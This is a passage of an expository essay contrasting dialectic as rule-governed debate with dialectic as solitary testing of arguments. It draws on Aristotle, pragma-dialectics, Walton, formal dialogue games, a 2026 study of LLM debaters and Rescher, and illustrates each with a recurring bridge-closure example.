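# Dialectic as rules for debate and dialectic as solitary testing of arguments

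## What are the two conceptions of dialectic, and where do they come from?

Dialectic is the practice of examining a claim by setting the arguments for it against the arguments against it. The word comes from a Greek verb meaning "to converse", and philosophers have used it since antiquity for two things that are easy to run together: a conversation with rules, and a way of thinking a question through. (Hegel and Marx used the same word for a process of development through contradiction, which is a different subject.)

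On the *procedural conception*, dialectic is a set of rules for an exchange between a proponent, who defends a claim, and an opponent, who challenges it. The rules determine whose turn it is, what each side has to answer, and how the outcome is decided. Pragma-dialectics, Frans van Eemeren and Rob Grootendorst's theory of argument, is an example. On the *inquiry conception*, dialectic is a method of testing a claim, alone or with someone else, by weighing the arguments for and against it. The philosopher Nicholas Rescher treats dialectic this way. People who write out the case against their own plan before acting on it are in effect using this method.

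The difference between the two conceptions matters because they don't always give the same answer. Anyone who hopes to settle a hard question by staging a debate needs a well-run debate to reach roughly the same conclusion as a careful weighing of the arguments. This includes the researchers who propose to check AI systems by having two of them argue before a judge.

### A bridge, and five terms

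Suppose a town is considering whether to close a bridge to lorries. Argument A, for closing it, is that an inspection found cracks. Argument B, in reply to A, is that the bridge passed its load test. Argument C, in reply to B, is that the test predates today's heavier lorries. C is a reason to stop relying on B, but is not itself a reason to close the bridge.

An *argument* is a set of premises offered in support of a conclusion. The *standpoint* is the claim in dispute, here that the bridge should be closed to lorries. A *commitment* is a statement that a party has accepted in the exchange and that the other side can hold them to, whether or not that party believes it. The *burden of proof* is the obligation to support a claim or give it up. A claim has *presumption* if people may accept it until someone gives a reason against it, as they may accept the load test until someone looks up its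 date.

Even the word "argument" is not quite neutral between the two conceptions. Krabbe and van Laar (2007), in *About Old and New Dialectic*, use it only for reasoning that someone uses to overcome another party's doubt, and they leave solitary reasoning out of their study. On that usage, a person reasoning alone has no arguments, whereas the wider sense of the word leaves open whether they do.

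Burdens of proof also look different in a debate than in solitary reasoning. Douglas Walton, in *How the Context of Dialogue of an Argument Influences Its Evaluation*, separates a global burden from local ones. The parties set the global burden at the opening, and it determines who has succeeded at the close. Local burdens apply to single moves, such as the duty to back up an assertion as soon as the other side challenges it. The psychologists Hahn and Oaksford doubted that local burdens serve any purpose, since a speaker who ignores a challenge runs only a small risk of failing to persuade. Walton grants that they have a point, but replies that an audience will judge a side less favorably if it cannot defend what it has just claimed. That is a sensible answer for trials and staged debates, but it makes the rule's usefulness depend on someone other than the two speakers.

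In the procedural version of the bridge example, the council's engineer is the proponent and a haulage firm is the opponent. The firm has to think of B itself, and the engineer has no duty to help if it doesn't. The rules that bind them determine when the engineer must answer and whether the firm may drop B and bring it back later. The exchange ends when one side gives way, a judge stops it, or time runs out. The result is an agreement or a verdict based on whatever the two parties happened to say.

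In the inquiry version, the engineer works alone and supplies A, B and C herself. Any rules apply to how she weighs the arguments, so B cannot count in full once C is on the page, whoever thought of it. The process has no fixed end, and she stops when she runs out of objections worth pursuing or when the council wants its answer. The result is a judgment of how well the reasons support closing the bridge, rather than an agreement. Each version has an obvious weakness. In the debate, the firm may be badly informed or may profit from pressing B however bad it is, while an engineer working alone may want the bridge shut and not look very hard for B.

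### Questioner and answerer in Aristotle's *Topics*

Both conceptions have an ancestor in a treatise in eight books from the fourth century BC. Aristotle, in the *Topics*, set out to find a way of reasoning from accepted opinions about any problem whatever, and of not tripping oneself up when under questioning. The setting he has in mind is usually a formal bout. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aristotle’s Logic* reconstructs it, one participant, the answerer, asserts a thesis. The other, the questioner, puts questions that in general allow only a yes or a no, collects the answers as premises, and tries to deduce a contradiction from them. There seem to have been judges or scorekeepers. (The main evidence for all this is the *Topics* itself, and Aristotle writes as if his readers knew the rules already, so some of it is reconstruction.)

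The twentieth-century philosopher Gilbert Ryle, quoted at length in *Aristotelian Dialectic* (Hill and Kagan, 1995), called the *Topics* a training manual for these duels and listed the ways to win one. The questioner wins by getting the answerer to contradict the thesis, or by driving him into resignation, silence, an infinite regress, mere abuse or outrageous paradox. The answerer wins by surviving until time is up, so the exercise needs a time limit. In much the same sporting spirit, Aristotle says that the questioner should bring out the most extravagant consequences of the answerer's position, and that the answerer should make it look as though the position, rather than he, is to blame for them.

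The questioner must argue from *endoxa*, which are opinions that everyone accepts, or most people, or the wise (all of them, most of them, or the most distinguished). Aristotle calls reasoning from such opinions dialectical. He calls reasoning a demonstration when it starts from premises that are true and primary, meaning that they command belief without support from anything else.

The disagreement over how to translate *endoxa* has become a disagreement about what dialectic is. If they are "generally accepted opinions", as Walton and the older English translation say, then a premise is good because the other party will probably grant it. The Stanford Encyclopedia's own reading also ties premises to what the other party will concede. On that reading, a dialectician keeps an inventory of what various types of people will accept, much as a doctor studies what is healthy for various types of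 patient. If *endoxa* are "reputable opinions", then a premise carries some authority. *The Nature And Purpose Of Dialectic* (2010) defends this second translation and follows the French scholar Jacques Brunschwig in distinguishing authority from probability. On this view, people may accept a statement because they have found it to be true or because everybody says it, but it is an *endoxon* because people of standing support it.

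The philology affects who has to accept the conclusion. If the premises merely suit the answerer, the conclusion binds only the answerer, but premises with reputable backing might yield a conclusion that any other critic would also have had to accept. This second result depends on the reputable people being reasonable and well informed, which *The Nature And Purpose Of Dialectic* openly assumes.

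### What the questioning can establish

One use of the exchange is to test a person who claims to know something. Aristotle calls this use peirastic, from the Greek for making trial. It relies on the principle that anyone who knows a subject has consistent beliefs about it. A questioner who draws a contradiction out of the answerer's replies has therefore shown that the answerer lacks the knowledge he claimed, and can do so without knowing the subject. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia, failing to find a contradiction in someone's beliefs does not prove that they are true.

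Alexander of Aphrodisias, one of the earliest commentators on the *Topics*, gives an example with a more positive result, which *The Nature And Purpose Of Dialectic* retells. Geometers posit that points exist and have no parts. Some people deny it. It is no use quoting geometry at them, since they reject one of its starting points, so the questioner looks for premises they will grant:

1. Anything limited has a limit.
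2. A limit is something other than the thing it limits.
3. A line therefore has a limit that is not the line itself.
4. That limit must be a point, because it cannot be a plane or a body, and there are only four candidates (point, line, plane, body).

So points exist. The argument works by elimination. Premise 3 rules out the line, and premise 4 rules out the plane and the body, which leaves one candidate. Alexander distinguishes this from persuasion. The questioner has proved a claim to someone who denies it, and if a qualified answerer has agreed to every step, then supposedly no objection remains and the result does not depend on the answerer's state of mind.

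The word "qualified" matters a great deal here. An alert opponent who denies that there are points would surely reject premise 4, because accepting a list of candidates that already includes "point" concedes most of what is in dispute. An answerer who has granted all four premises can still reject the conclusion by withdrawing one of them. Aristotle recommends practising this, which he calls converting an argument: if the conclusion is false and follows from the premises, at least one premise must be rejected. Alexander's questioner has therefore not proved that there are points, but has shown something useful, that nobody can consistently accept all four premises and deny the conclusion.

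### Why the same book supports both readings

At the start of Book VIII Aristotle divides the questioner's task into three steps: choose the ground of attack, arrange the questions in one's own mind, then put them to the other party. Choosing the ground, he writes, is the same problem for the philosopher as for the dialectician. Arranging the questions concerns only the dialectician, because he has to deal with another person, who may refuse a true and familiar premise because he sees where it leads. The questioner therefore has to start with premises far from the conclusion, and even ask for extra ones that serve only to conceal it. A man investigating by himself has nobody to conceal the conclusion from, and may well want premises as close to the question as he can get.

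This division explains much of why we have inherited two conceptions of dialectic. Books II to VI are mostly a collection of *topoi*, patterns for finding arguments, which a solitary thinker can use as well as a debater can. One of them allows the step from "what is useful is good" to "a useful person is a good person". The rules of the contest come largely from Book VIII, and a reader who starts there will see dialectic as something like the duel Ryle describes. Other scholars, Terence Irwin most fully, take dialectic to be a method of argument from common beliefs and place it at the centre of Aristotle's philosophy. The best evidence for their view is in Book I, where Aristotle says that his treatise is useful for training, casual encounters and the philosophical sciences. He includes the sciences because someone who can raise difficulties on both sides of a subject will more easily detect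 truth and error in it.

Even Book VIII, with its rules for debate, includes advice on testing arguments alone. Aristotle advises an answerer to try attacking a thesis by himself before defending it against anyone else. Towards the end of the book, he tells students to look for arguments both for and against any proposition, and to argue with themselves if they can find no partner. He thinks this habit is useful beyond training. For knowledge and philosophic wisdom, he writes, it is "no mean instrument" to hold in one view the results of two rival hypotheses, since it then only remains to choose the right one. He adds that choosing rightly takes natural ability, but offers no procedure for it. Hill and Kagan quote a related remark from the *Sophistical Refutations*, his appendix on fallacies, that a person whom others easily lead into false reasoning may well make the same errors when thinking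 alone.

Plato, Aristotle's teacher, had already described thinking as a conversation. In the *Theaetetus*, Socrates calls it "a talk which the soul has with itself". The soul asks itself questions and answers them, affirms and denies, and when it settles on one answer and is no longer divided, we call that its judgment. *Interaction, Dialogue, Polyphony*, a reference article from the French research laboratory ICAR, quotes the passage in full. Plato repeats the idea in the *Sophist*. Socrates offers it tentatively, as a description of thinking rather than advice on how to think well. The passage establishes that one person can both ask and answer questions in thought, but it leaves open whether people question themselves as hard as an opponent would.

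Aristotle writes that questioner and answerer share a common purpose, and commentators have disagreed for centuries about what it is. According to *The Nature And Purpose Of Dialectic*, medieval authors took it to be conducting the disputation by its norms, while Alexander and the Renaissance commentators took it to be testing the thesis. This is nearly the same split as the one between the two conceptions. The paper argues that the modern theorists who invoke Aristotle, Walton and the pragma-dialecticians, have kept the element of agreement but dropped the testing. It considers James Freeman the true heir, although he does not discuss Aristotle's dialectic. Walton and Freeman differ on how a claim gains presumption. For Walton, a party wins it from a particular opponent by shifting the burden of proof, whereas for Freeman it depends on whether the belief comes from perception, memory, common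 knowledge or expert opinion. On Freeman's account, the report of cracks in the bridge would deserve presumption if inspectors are generally reliable about cracks, regardless of what the haulage firm has conceded.

In *Dialectic, Persuasion and Science in Aristotle*, Jamie Dow argues against a "multi-tool" view that divides dialectic by its uses. He holds that training, encounters and philosophy all draw on the same kind of reasoning, which improves somebody's epistemic position. He may be right about the reasoning, but there is still a difference in Book VIII between a person who must get an opponent to accept premises and one who need not.

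Aristotle's use of the word "dialectic" favors the procedural reading, since he distinguishes the dialectician from the person who investigates alone. His remarks about its purpose give some support to both readings. He distinguishes people who compete from people who discuss things together in a spirit of inquiry, and he says there are no established rules for arguing for the sake of training and examination. But he also says that because such arguments serve practice and examination, one sometimes has to reason to false conclusions. This counts less against the inquiry reading than it may seem to, because nobody can test a true thesis without building the best case for its denial. The inquiry conception adopts Aristotle's tools and one of his stated purposes, but it doesn't quite match his use of the word.

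### Walton's "inquiry dialogue" is something else

In the modern literature, "inquiry dialogue" is one of six types of dialogue that Walton and Erik Krabbe classified in 1995, and it is different from the inquiry conception. Later work added a seventh type, discovery. Each type is a model of how an exchange of that kind should go. Walton defines the types by their starting situation, each participant's goal, and the aim of the dialogue as a whole.

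| Type of dialogue | Starts from | Aim of the whole |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | Conflict of opinions | Resolve or clarify the issue |
| Inquiry | Need for proof | Prove or disprove a hypothesis |
| Discovery | Facts that need explaining | Pick the best hypothesis to test |
| Negotiation | Conflict of interests | A settlement both sides can live with |
| Information-seeking | Lack of information | Exchange information |
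| Deliberation | A practical choice | Coordinate goals and actions |
| Eristic | Personal conflict | Bring out what the conflict is really about |

One conversation can pass through several types of dialogue. In a stock example, two people deliberate about how to hang a picture, decide they need a hammer and a nail, and then negotiate over who fetches which. The discussion about the bridge could also change type. It is a persuasion dialogue if an engineer and a haulage firm hold fixed positions, and a deliberation if a council wants to find the best plan for its traffic.

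Persuasion dialogue is the type nearest to Aristotle's bouts. Walton says that one party rationally persuades another of a claim if the second did not already accept it, the first presents an argument for it, the second accepts every premise, and the argument is valid by the criteria they set at the opening. The second party must then accept the claim or, if the dialogue is still open, argue back. The definition does not require the premises to be true.

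Inquiry dialogue is cooperative, unlike persuasion dialogue, which is adversarial. The participants want to establish that a statement is true, that it is false, or that the evidence cannot decide it. Krabbe and van Laar note that nobody needs to favour the statement at the start. Inquiry is still an exchange between people, with an opening, permitted moves and a close, so five surveyors inquiring into the state of a bridge would be following a procedure. In the strict form, once the participants accept a statement as true, they must keep accepting it until the close, so that nobody needs to reopen the matter afterwards. Walton relaxes this rule where there is more uncertainty. An engineer working alone is not bound by it. She can accept on Monday that the load test settles the question, then change her mind on Tuesday when she sees the date on the report.

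## How do the rules of a critical discussion work?

Van Eemeren and Grootendorst, of the University of Amsterdam, wrote the best-known rules for an exchange between a proponent and an opponent. They published a first version in 1984 and a revised one in 2004, in *A Systematic Theory of Argumentation*. Two chapters of that book also appeared in Spanish. *Reglas para una discusión crítica* (2009) sets out a technical procedure, and *Código de conducta para discutidores razonables* (2010) reduces it to ten rules for everyday use.

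The rules describe a *critical discussion*, an ideal exchange in which two parties try to resolve a difference of opinion on its merits. Nobody argues exactly like this, but analysts compare real arguments with the model to work out what each remark contributes and where the argument went wrong. *Investigations And The Critical Discussion Model* (2006) points out that the model covers what Walton and Krabbe call persuasion dialogue. In the definition van Eemeren and Andone use in *Argumentation and communicative practices*, the parties are trying to make a standpoint acceptable to "a rational judge who judges reasonably". *Argument schemes* states that this is a more modest aim than definitively proving the standpoint true.

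### The four stages

In the *confrontation stage*, one party puts forward a standpoint and the other expresses doubt about it. Either party may do so on any subject, regardless of status, so a junior clerk may express doubt about the chief engineer's standpoint.

In the *opening stage*, the doubter challenges the other party to defend the standpoint, and the other party must either accept the challenge or withdraw. The two then list the premises they share and agree on which logic to use, which types of argument to allow, how to check a disputed fact, and what will count as success. They also take on the roles of proponent and opponent, which pragma-dialectics calls *protagonist* and *antagonist*. The doubter usually becomes the opponent, but the parties may arrange it otherwise (Visser, Bex and colleagues, 2011, *Correspondence between the pragma-dialectical discussion model and the argument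 interchange format*). If the doubter will not accept any shared premises or rules, the other party no longer has to defend the standpoint, and van Eemeren and Grootendorst advise the two not to start the discussion.

In the *argumentation stage*, the proponent gives arguments and the opponent accepts or questions them. The proponent must answer each criticism or withdraw the argument and try another. The opponent has no duty to criticize, and may accept the first argument if they find it convincing. The parties take turns and may not simply repeat themselves. Either may ask for clarification at any point in the discussion, and the other must provide it.

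In the *concluding stage*, the parties establish the result. Either the proponent retracts the standpoint or the opponent retracts the doubt. If neither happens, the discussion is over but the dispute isn't resolved.

### Ten rules, and fallacies as breaches of them

The everyday code lists what the parties must not do at each stage. The bridge dispute supplies an example of each offense.

| Rule | What it requires | A breach |
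|---|---|---|
| 1. Freedom | Neither party may stop the other from advancing or doubting a standpoint | The haulage firm threatens to sue the engineer if she raises the subject |
| 2. Obligation to defend | Anyone who advances a standpoint must defend it on request | The engineer tells the firm to prove that the bridge is safe |
| 3. Standpoint | An attack must address the standpoint that the other party advanced | The firm attacks a ban on lorries throughout the town |
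| 4. Relevance | A party must defend a standpoint with argument, and the argument must bear on it | The engineer talks about her thirty years with the council |
| 5. Unexpressed premise | Neither party may invent premises for the other, or disown premises it left unsaid | The firm claims the engineer thinks every crack is dangerous |
| 6. Starting point | Neither party may pass off a premise as agreed, or deny one that is | The engineer refers to "this unsafe bridge" as if nobody disputed it |
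| 7. Validity | Reasoning that a party presents as formally conclusive must be logically valid | The engineer reasons that weak bridges crack, this one has cracked, and so it must be weak |
| 8. Argument scheme | Other reasoning must use a suitable type of argument, and use it correctly | The engineer predicts a collapse because a bridge of quite another design fell down |
| 9. Concluding | After a failed defense the proponent drops the standpoint; after a conclusive one the opponent drops the doubt | The firm runs out of objections and goes on doubting |
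| 10. Language use | The parties must speak clearly and interpret each other fairly | The firm accepts a ban on "heavy" vehicles and later says it meant tanks |

Pragma-dialectics defines a fallacy as a breach of one of these rules, according to ICAR's dictionary of argumentation. Logic textbooks traditionally define a fallacy as an argument that seems valid but is not, a problem that only rule 7 deals with directly. A threat contains no inference, but it counts as a fallacy in pragma-dialectics because it prevents the discussion from resolving anything. Whether a move is fallacious can also depend on what the parties have agreed. For example, citing the load test as common ground breaches rule 6 unless both sides accepted it at the opening.

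People also need the right attitudes and social conditions to follow the rules. Van Eemeren and Grootendorst call the rules first-order conditions for a critical discussion. The second-order conditions concern the parties' state of mind, since they must be willing to state their views and listen to criticism. The third-order conditions are social, such as the absence of a superior who dictates what a party must conclude. The rules cannot create the second- and third-order conditions, but education may help with the second and political freedom with the third.

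### Why have an opponent and a procedure?

If the engineer has good reasons, it isn't obvious why she needs a procedure as well. Van Eemeren and Grootendorst answer with an argument from the German philosopher Hans Albert, known as the Münchhausen trilemma after the baron who claimed to have pulled himself out of a swamp by his own hair. Suppose that someone wants to justify a claim once and for all. The justification will use premises, and those premises need a justification too. There are three ways this can go:

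1. Each premise needs a further premise, without end.
2. The chain loops back, and the premises support one another in a circle.
3. The person stops at some premise that has no further support.

Most people who try to justify a claim stop at a premise that they call axiomatic or self-evident. This shields the premise from criticism and may turn it into a dogma.

Van Eemeren and Grootendorst conclude that we should stop looking for final justifications. They adopt critical rationalism, which they trace to Karl Popper. It holds that all human thinking is fallible and that we can only test claims by criticizing them. Because a statement and its negation cannot both be true, if an opponent shows that the standpoint conflicts with something the proponent has conceded, the proponent must give up one or the other. On this view, a person is reasonable by virtue of submitting to this kind of criticism,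 and the rules exist to make it orderly.

Christoph Lumer, a philosopher who defends the rival view that argument should produce justified belief, thinks the trilemma is false. In *Pragma-Dialectics And The Function Of Argumentation*, Lumer (2006) finds a hidden premise in it, that deduction from true premises is the only acceptable kind of justification. Observation does not start from premises that already need support, and induction can support a conclusion that goes beyond its premises. An inspector who has looked at the cracks can therefore sensibly end the chain of reasons there. Inspectors make mistakes, as a critical rationalist could reply, so their reports may need checking, but the reports can still justify beliefs.

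Lumer seems to have the stronger argument here. In any case, a critical discussion also stops at the premises the parties happen to share. Van Eemeren and Grootendorst can fairly say that this stopping point binds only these two parties, for this one discussion, and that anyone may reopen the question later. One can accept that as a good reason for having an opponent without accepting the trilemma.

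Van Eemeren and Grootendorst judge a set of rules by two standards adapted from earlier work by Else Barth and Erik Krabbe. Rules have *problem validity* if they help to resolve a difference of opinion, and *conventional validity* if the parties accept them. They regard their own rules as necessary but not sufficient for resolving a dispute reasonably, and say that theorists can only propose rules and defend them.

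Some evidence on conventional validity comes from a series of experiments by van Eemeren, Bart Garssen and Bert Meuffels, published together in 2009, on how ordinary people judge moves in a discussion. People's judgments of what is reasonable matched the rules fairly well, although the experiments covered only about four of the ten rules.

The case for problem validity is more theoretical. Lumer complains that van Eemeren and Grootendorst never show that their rules resolve disputes better than the alternatives would, and borrows a joke from the philosopher Alvin Goldman: if consensus is all we want, we should hire a mediator who secretly finds out which party gives way more easily and then works on that one. Van Eemeren and Grootendorst say that the main aim is to test standpoints as critically as possible, not to produce as much agreement as possible, which rules out the mediator. But this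 aim also means that nobody can measure problem validity by counting settled disputes, so they need another measure of how well a discussion has tested a claim.

### How a discussion reaches a result

The full 2004 procedure has fifteen rules, numbered differently from the ten everyday rules. The most important of the fifteen determine how two people who disagree can reach a result without asking a third person to decide.

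An opponent can attack an argument's *content*, meaning its premises, or its *force*, meaning the support that the premises give to the standpoint. If the firm questions a premise, the parties first check whether it is on their list of shared starting points. If it is, the attack fails. Otherwise, they can check the premise by whatever method they agreed on at the opening, such as looking it up in an encyclopedia, or they can hold a sub-discussion with the premise as its standpoint. The premise stands if the engineer defends it successfully in the sub-discussion.

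Under the 1984 version, the parties could also settle a premise by observing something together. According to Lumer, the 2004 version dropped this option and added the sub-discussion. The omission is odd for a dispute about cracks in a bridge, though the parties could presumably still agree in the opening stage to inspect the bridge.

An attack on the force of an argument leads to a different check. If the proponent has stated the reasoning in full and relies on its logical validity, the parties test it with the logic they agreed on. (Van Eemeren and Grootendorst recommend dialogue logic, which sets out a proof as a game between two players.) Most everyday reasoning is not like this, so the parties have to reconstruct which *argument scheme*, or type of argument, the proponent is using. Van Eemeren and Grootendorst recognize three main ones:

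- An argument from a sign treats one thing as typical of another, as cracks may be of weakness.
- An argument from comparison carries a conclusion over from a similar case.
- A causal argument predicts an effect from its cause.

The parties then ask whether they agreed to allow this scheme and whether this use of it satisfies its critical questions. For an argument by comparison, these questions include whether the two cases are alike in the respects that matter and whether a third, similar case turned out differently.

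These checks determine the outcome. In Visser and colleagues' account of the rule, the opponent has conclusively attacked a standpoint after successfully attacking the content or the force of every argument for it. The proponent has conclusively defended it if both the content and the force of at least one argument survive. The proponent must retract the standpoint after a conclusive attack, and the opponent must retract the doubt after a conclusive defense.

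Neither result settles much beyond the discussion. If the engineer has to retract her standpoint, that does not show that the bridge should stay open, which would need a separate discussion. If she wins, she need not defend the same standpoint again to the same firm on the same premises and rules. Van Eemeren and Grootendorst borrow this principle from the legal ban on trying someone twice for one offense. But she has to defend it again if the firm brings new premises or a cycling club challenges her. Her success also depends on how hard the firm tried, because a premise that nobody questions is accepted without being checked.

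All of this relies on the agreements from the opening stage, which Lumer thinks are an illusion. Real people do not have time to agree on a logic, a list of premises and a way to check facts, and would probably fail if they tried. They may also change their minds halfway through. Van Eemeren and Grootendorst partly concede this by allowing that people tacitly assume more or less the same rules. That makes the model more realistic but less able to produce a clear result, because the parties can disagree about which premises they tacitly share.

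### The bridge dispute, turn by turn

Suppose the engineer defends the closure and the firm only doubts that it is a good idea. The numbers refer to the ten everyday rules.

| Stage | What happens | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Confrontation | The engineer says that the council should close the bridge to lorries | 1: she may advance any standpoint |
| Confrontation | The firm says it is not convinced | 1: it may doubt any standpoint |
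| Opening | The firm asks for reasons, and the engineer agrees to give them | 2: she must defend what she advanced |
| Opening | They agree to rely on the inspection report and the national bridge manual, and to allow arguments from signs | 6 and 8: both will bind them later |
| Argumentation | The engineer argues that the inspection found cracks | 4: her argument must bear on the closure |
| Argumentation | The firm asks what cracks have to do with lorries, and she admits to assuming that cracks like these are a sign of a weak deck | 5: she must own her unstated premise |
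| Argumentation | The firm doubts that there are any cracks; she points to the inspection report, and the firm drops the point | 6: it may not deny an agreed starting point |
| Argumentation | The firm asks whether cracks like these really indicate weakness, and she shows that the manual lists them as a warning sign | 8: her argument must survive the critical questions |
| Concluding | The firm has no more questions and withdraws its doubt | 9: it may not go on doubting after a conclusive defense |

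If the manual had listed the cracks as harmless, the engineer would have had to give another argument or retract her standpoint.

The load test never comes up in this exchange. The firm knows that the bridge passed, and this is its best argument, but its role only lets it express doubts. It could ask whether a cracked bridge might still be strong enough and hope that the engineer mentions the test herself.

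Lumer's most telling complaint about the rules is that, in the basic model, the opponent may not say that the proponent's standpoint or premises are false. The opponent may only accept them, decline to accept them or ask for a justification, and so cannot point out the proponent's errors or contribute any knowledge of their own. Lumer finds it ironic that followers of critical rationalism, which demands that people try to refute claims with counter-evidence, left counter-evidence out.

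Van Eemeren and Grootendorst had already given a partial answer in their 2004 book. If the firm believes that the bridge should stay open, the dispute is *mixed*, and each party is both the proponent of its own standpoint and the opponent of the other's. Each has the burden of proof for what it has said, so the parties only need to decide who goes first. Traditionally, whoever challenges the established view goes first, but van Eemeren and Grootendorst note that critics have found this conservative.

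When each side both defends its own standpoint and questions the other's, the firm can cite the load test as an argument for keeping the bridge open. The engineer, as opponent, can then ask whether a test done before lorries became heavier is any evidence that the bridge can carry today's lorries. If the firm has no answer and no other argument, it must retract its standpoint. Even then, the engineer must still defend her own standpoint with the evidence of the cracks.

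So the firm can now present its evidence, but the engineer's reply is harder to fit within the rules. The age of the test is no reason to close the bridge, so she cannot use it to defend her own standpoint. She has to raise it as a question or start a sub-discussion in which she defends the claim that the test is out of date.

A harder problem arises if both arguments survive. Each party would then have to withdraw its doubts about the other's standpoint, leaving them both committed to closing the bridge and to keeping it open. They would know that one standpoint had to be dropped, but not which. The fifteen rules deal with one standpoint at a time, and none of them covers how to weigh the cracks against the load test, which is most of what the engineer working alone has to do.

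### Formal games and their commitment stores

Logicians and computer scientists have built stricter versions of such exchanges, often to run on a computer. Many give each speaker a *commitment store*, a public list of the speaker's commitments that changes with every move. The idea comes from the philosopher Charles Hamblin's book *Fallacies* (1970).

With the list, a player can catch an evasive opponent mechanically. Visser and colleagues describe a rule from DC, a game the logician Mackenzie published in 1979. If you ask me why a statement is true when it follows immediately from things you have already accepted, I can demand that you resolve the matter. You must then either accept the statement or take back one of the things it follows from.

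Visser (2016), in *A dialogue game for critical discussion*, turned van Eemeren and Grootendorst's model into a dialogue game with three versions. The first has rules for starting and stopping the game, making moves, ordering them and recording commitments. The later two add speech acts and more complex argument structures.

The computer scientist Henry Prakken published another well-known framework in 2006. It has six kinds of move. Robinson, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue*, adapted it as follows, where *p* is any statement and *S* is a set of premises:

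| Move | Usual replies | Effect on the speaker's commitments |
|---|---|---|
| Claim *p* | Ask why *p*, claim the opposite, concede *p*, or question *p* | Adds *p* |
| Ask why *p* | Give *S* as reasons for *p*, claim *S*, or retract *p* | None |
| *p* since *S* | Ask why, concede or question any premise in *S* | Adds the premises |
| Question *p* (ask for the other side's view) | Claim *p*, claim the opposite, or retract *p* | None |
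| Concede *p* | None | Adds *p* |
| Retract *p* | None | Removes *p* |

A party wins when the other side concedes the winner's initial claim or retracts its own.

Lumer's complaint does not apply to this game, because an opponent may answer a claim with its opposite. The firm can claim that the bridge should stay open and, when the engineer asks why, give the load test as its reason. But the game is weaker than a critical discussion in two other respects. The listed replies to a reason all concern its premises, so the firm can ask whether there are cracks but has no standard way to ask whether cracks are a reason to close the bridge. The game also has no rule that determines when a party has been beaten, so a debater can lose only by conceding or retracting.

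That second weakness mattered when language models (AI systems that generate text) played the game. In August 2026, Robinson and colleagues reported on 192 debates about government intervention in healthcare, immigration and welfare. The debaters were 13 computer science students and nine AI systems built from three models, GPT-4o, Grok 3 and Mistral Medium. Each model had a basic version, a version that divided the work among several specialized agents, and one that could also look up examples of political arguments. The software assigned each debater a left-wing or right-wing position. A language model sorted every sentence into one of the six moves and kept the record of commitments. Debates without a winner after 40 turns, or after 30 minutes if a human took part, counted as draws.

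The researchers then ranked the 22 debaters twice, once by who won under the rules and once by how persuasive they seemed. For the second ranking, 3,234 people compared excerpts from the debates and gave 9,702 judgments. The AI systems took the top nine places for persuasiveness, but a student came first under the rules. The two systems that readers found most persuasive came 13th and 14th under the rules, and the student whom readers ranked last came 10th. About 38% of pairs of debaters were in opposite orders in the two rankings.

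Robinson and colleagues conclude that rhetorically polished arguments are not reliably logically sound. The two rankings clearly differ, but the results favor the students less than this suggests. Under the rules, students took five of the top ten places (the paper's text gives six, but its ranking shows five) and all of the bottom eight. The average AI system came 8th and the average student about 14th, so the AI systems still did better overall, though by a smaller margin than in the other ranking.

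It is also doubtful that the first ranking measures logic. Each AI system judged for itself whether it had conceded or retracted, and Robinson and colleagues acknowledge that some models may give in more readily than others. The instructions may have made this worse by ranking concessions and retractions as the least persuasive moves. A critical discussion would at least have required the parties to check whether an attack had succeeded and to retract if it had. The researchers ran no significance tests, and the second-placed debater, the basic version of Mistral Medium, never faced a human. All three models were also more than a year old when the study appeared. The study does show fairly well that readers' impressions of a debate are a poor guide to who will win it under a given set of rules.

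## How can one person test arguments dialectically alone?

A person who tests arguments alone needs some substitute for an opponent. In *Dialectics: A Controversy-Oriented Approach to the Theory of Knowledge*, Rescher (1977) starts with the rules of formal public disputation between two people and adapts them into a method of inquiry for one, which he calls "unilateral dialectics".

### From a disputation to an inquiry

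Artikis, Sergot and Pitt (2006), in *An Executable Specification of a Formal Argumentation Protocol*, describe Rescher's disputation as a game for three players: the proponent, the opponent and a *determiner*, who decides whether the proponent has successfully defended the thesis. The proponent and opponent have three kinds of assertion to work with:

- A *categorical assertion* states that something is the case. Only the proponent makes these.
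- A *cautious assertion* states that something is the case "for all you have shown". Only the opponent makes these.
- A *provisoed assertion* states that one thing generally holds provided that another does. Either party may make one, but must also assert the condition, categorically or cautiously according to role.

The proponent opens by asserting the thesis, and from then on each side tries to leave the other with something to answer. Pinto, in *Dialectic and the Structure of Argument*, explains what a good argument achieves in such an exchange. It seldom compels the other party to agree, at least outside mathematics, but it does oblige them either to concede the conclusion or to argue against it. The conclusion then has presumption, and the burden of proof has moved to whoever still rejects it. The bridge dispute might go like this:

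| Move | Kind of assertion | Who has the burden now |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer: the council should close the bridge to lorries | Categorical | The engineer |
| Firm: for all you have shown, it should not | Cautious | The engineer |
| Engineer: a council should generally close a bridge that has cracks, and this one has | Provisoed and categorical | The firm |
| Firm: a cracked bridge can generally stay open if it passed its load test, and for all you have shown, this one did | Provisoed and cautious | The engineer |
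| Engineer: a cracked bridge should generally close if its load test predates today's lorries, and this test does | Provisoed and categorical | The firm |

The general claims in the last three rows do not contradict one another, because "generally" leaves room for exceptions. In a deductive proof, an extra premise can never undo a conclusion, but here each new fact can. The burden of proof is also unequal, since the engineer has to establish everything she relies on, while the firm never has to prove that the bridge passed its test.

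The proponent wins if both parties accept the thesis, and the opponent wins if the proponent gives it up. Otherwise the determiner judges the plausibility of the claims that the opponent never conceded. A party who does not challenge a claim counts as having conceded it.

In the solitary version, the engineer makes both sides' moves. Rescher describes this as an evidential cost-benefit analysis, and he holds that controversy and inquiry have the same structure. In the bridge case, one could say the thesis has the benefit of fitting the evidence of the cracks. Its drawback is that anyone who accepts it must explain away a load test the bridge passed. This drawback is fairly small if the test is out of date, but it would be large if the test were recent.

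The engineer also has to be her own determiner, which makes the rule about silence riskier. If a haulage firm with money at stake raises no objection to a claim, that is some evidence that there is little to say against it. The engineer's own failure to think of an objection is weaker evidence, because she may just be tired of looking.

Rescher objects to Cartesian theories that begin by asking how I can convince myself, and he prefers to ask how people convince one another. On his view, the lone inquirer should therefore judge by a community's standards. Pinto quotes Rescher as holding that rational controversy is impossible without objective standards of this kind, and tentatively disagrees. He suspects that people who argue make up the rules about what creates a presumption, and can challenge those rules as they go. If I say that a child has a fever because her forehead is warm, you may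 reply that we should wait for a thermometer, and we can then discuss whose practice is better. Someone working alone loses more on Pinto's account than on Rescher's, because nobody else is there to challenge the rules they use.

### Which objections does an arguer have to answer?

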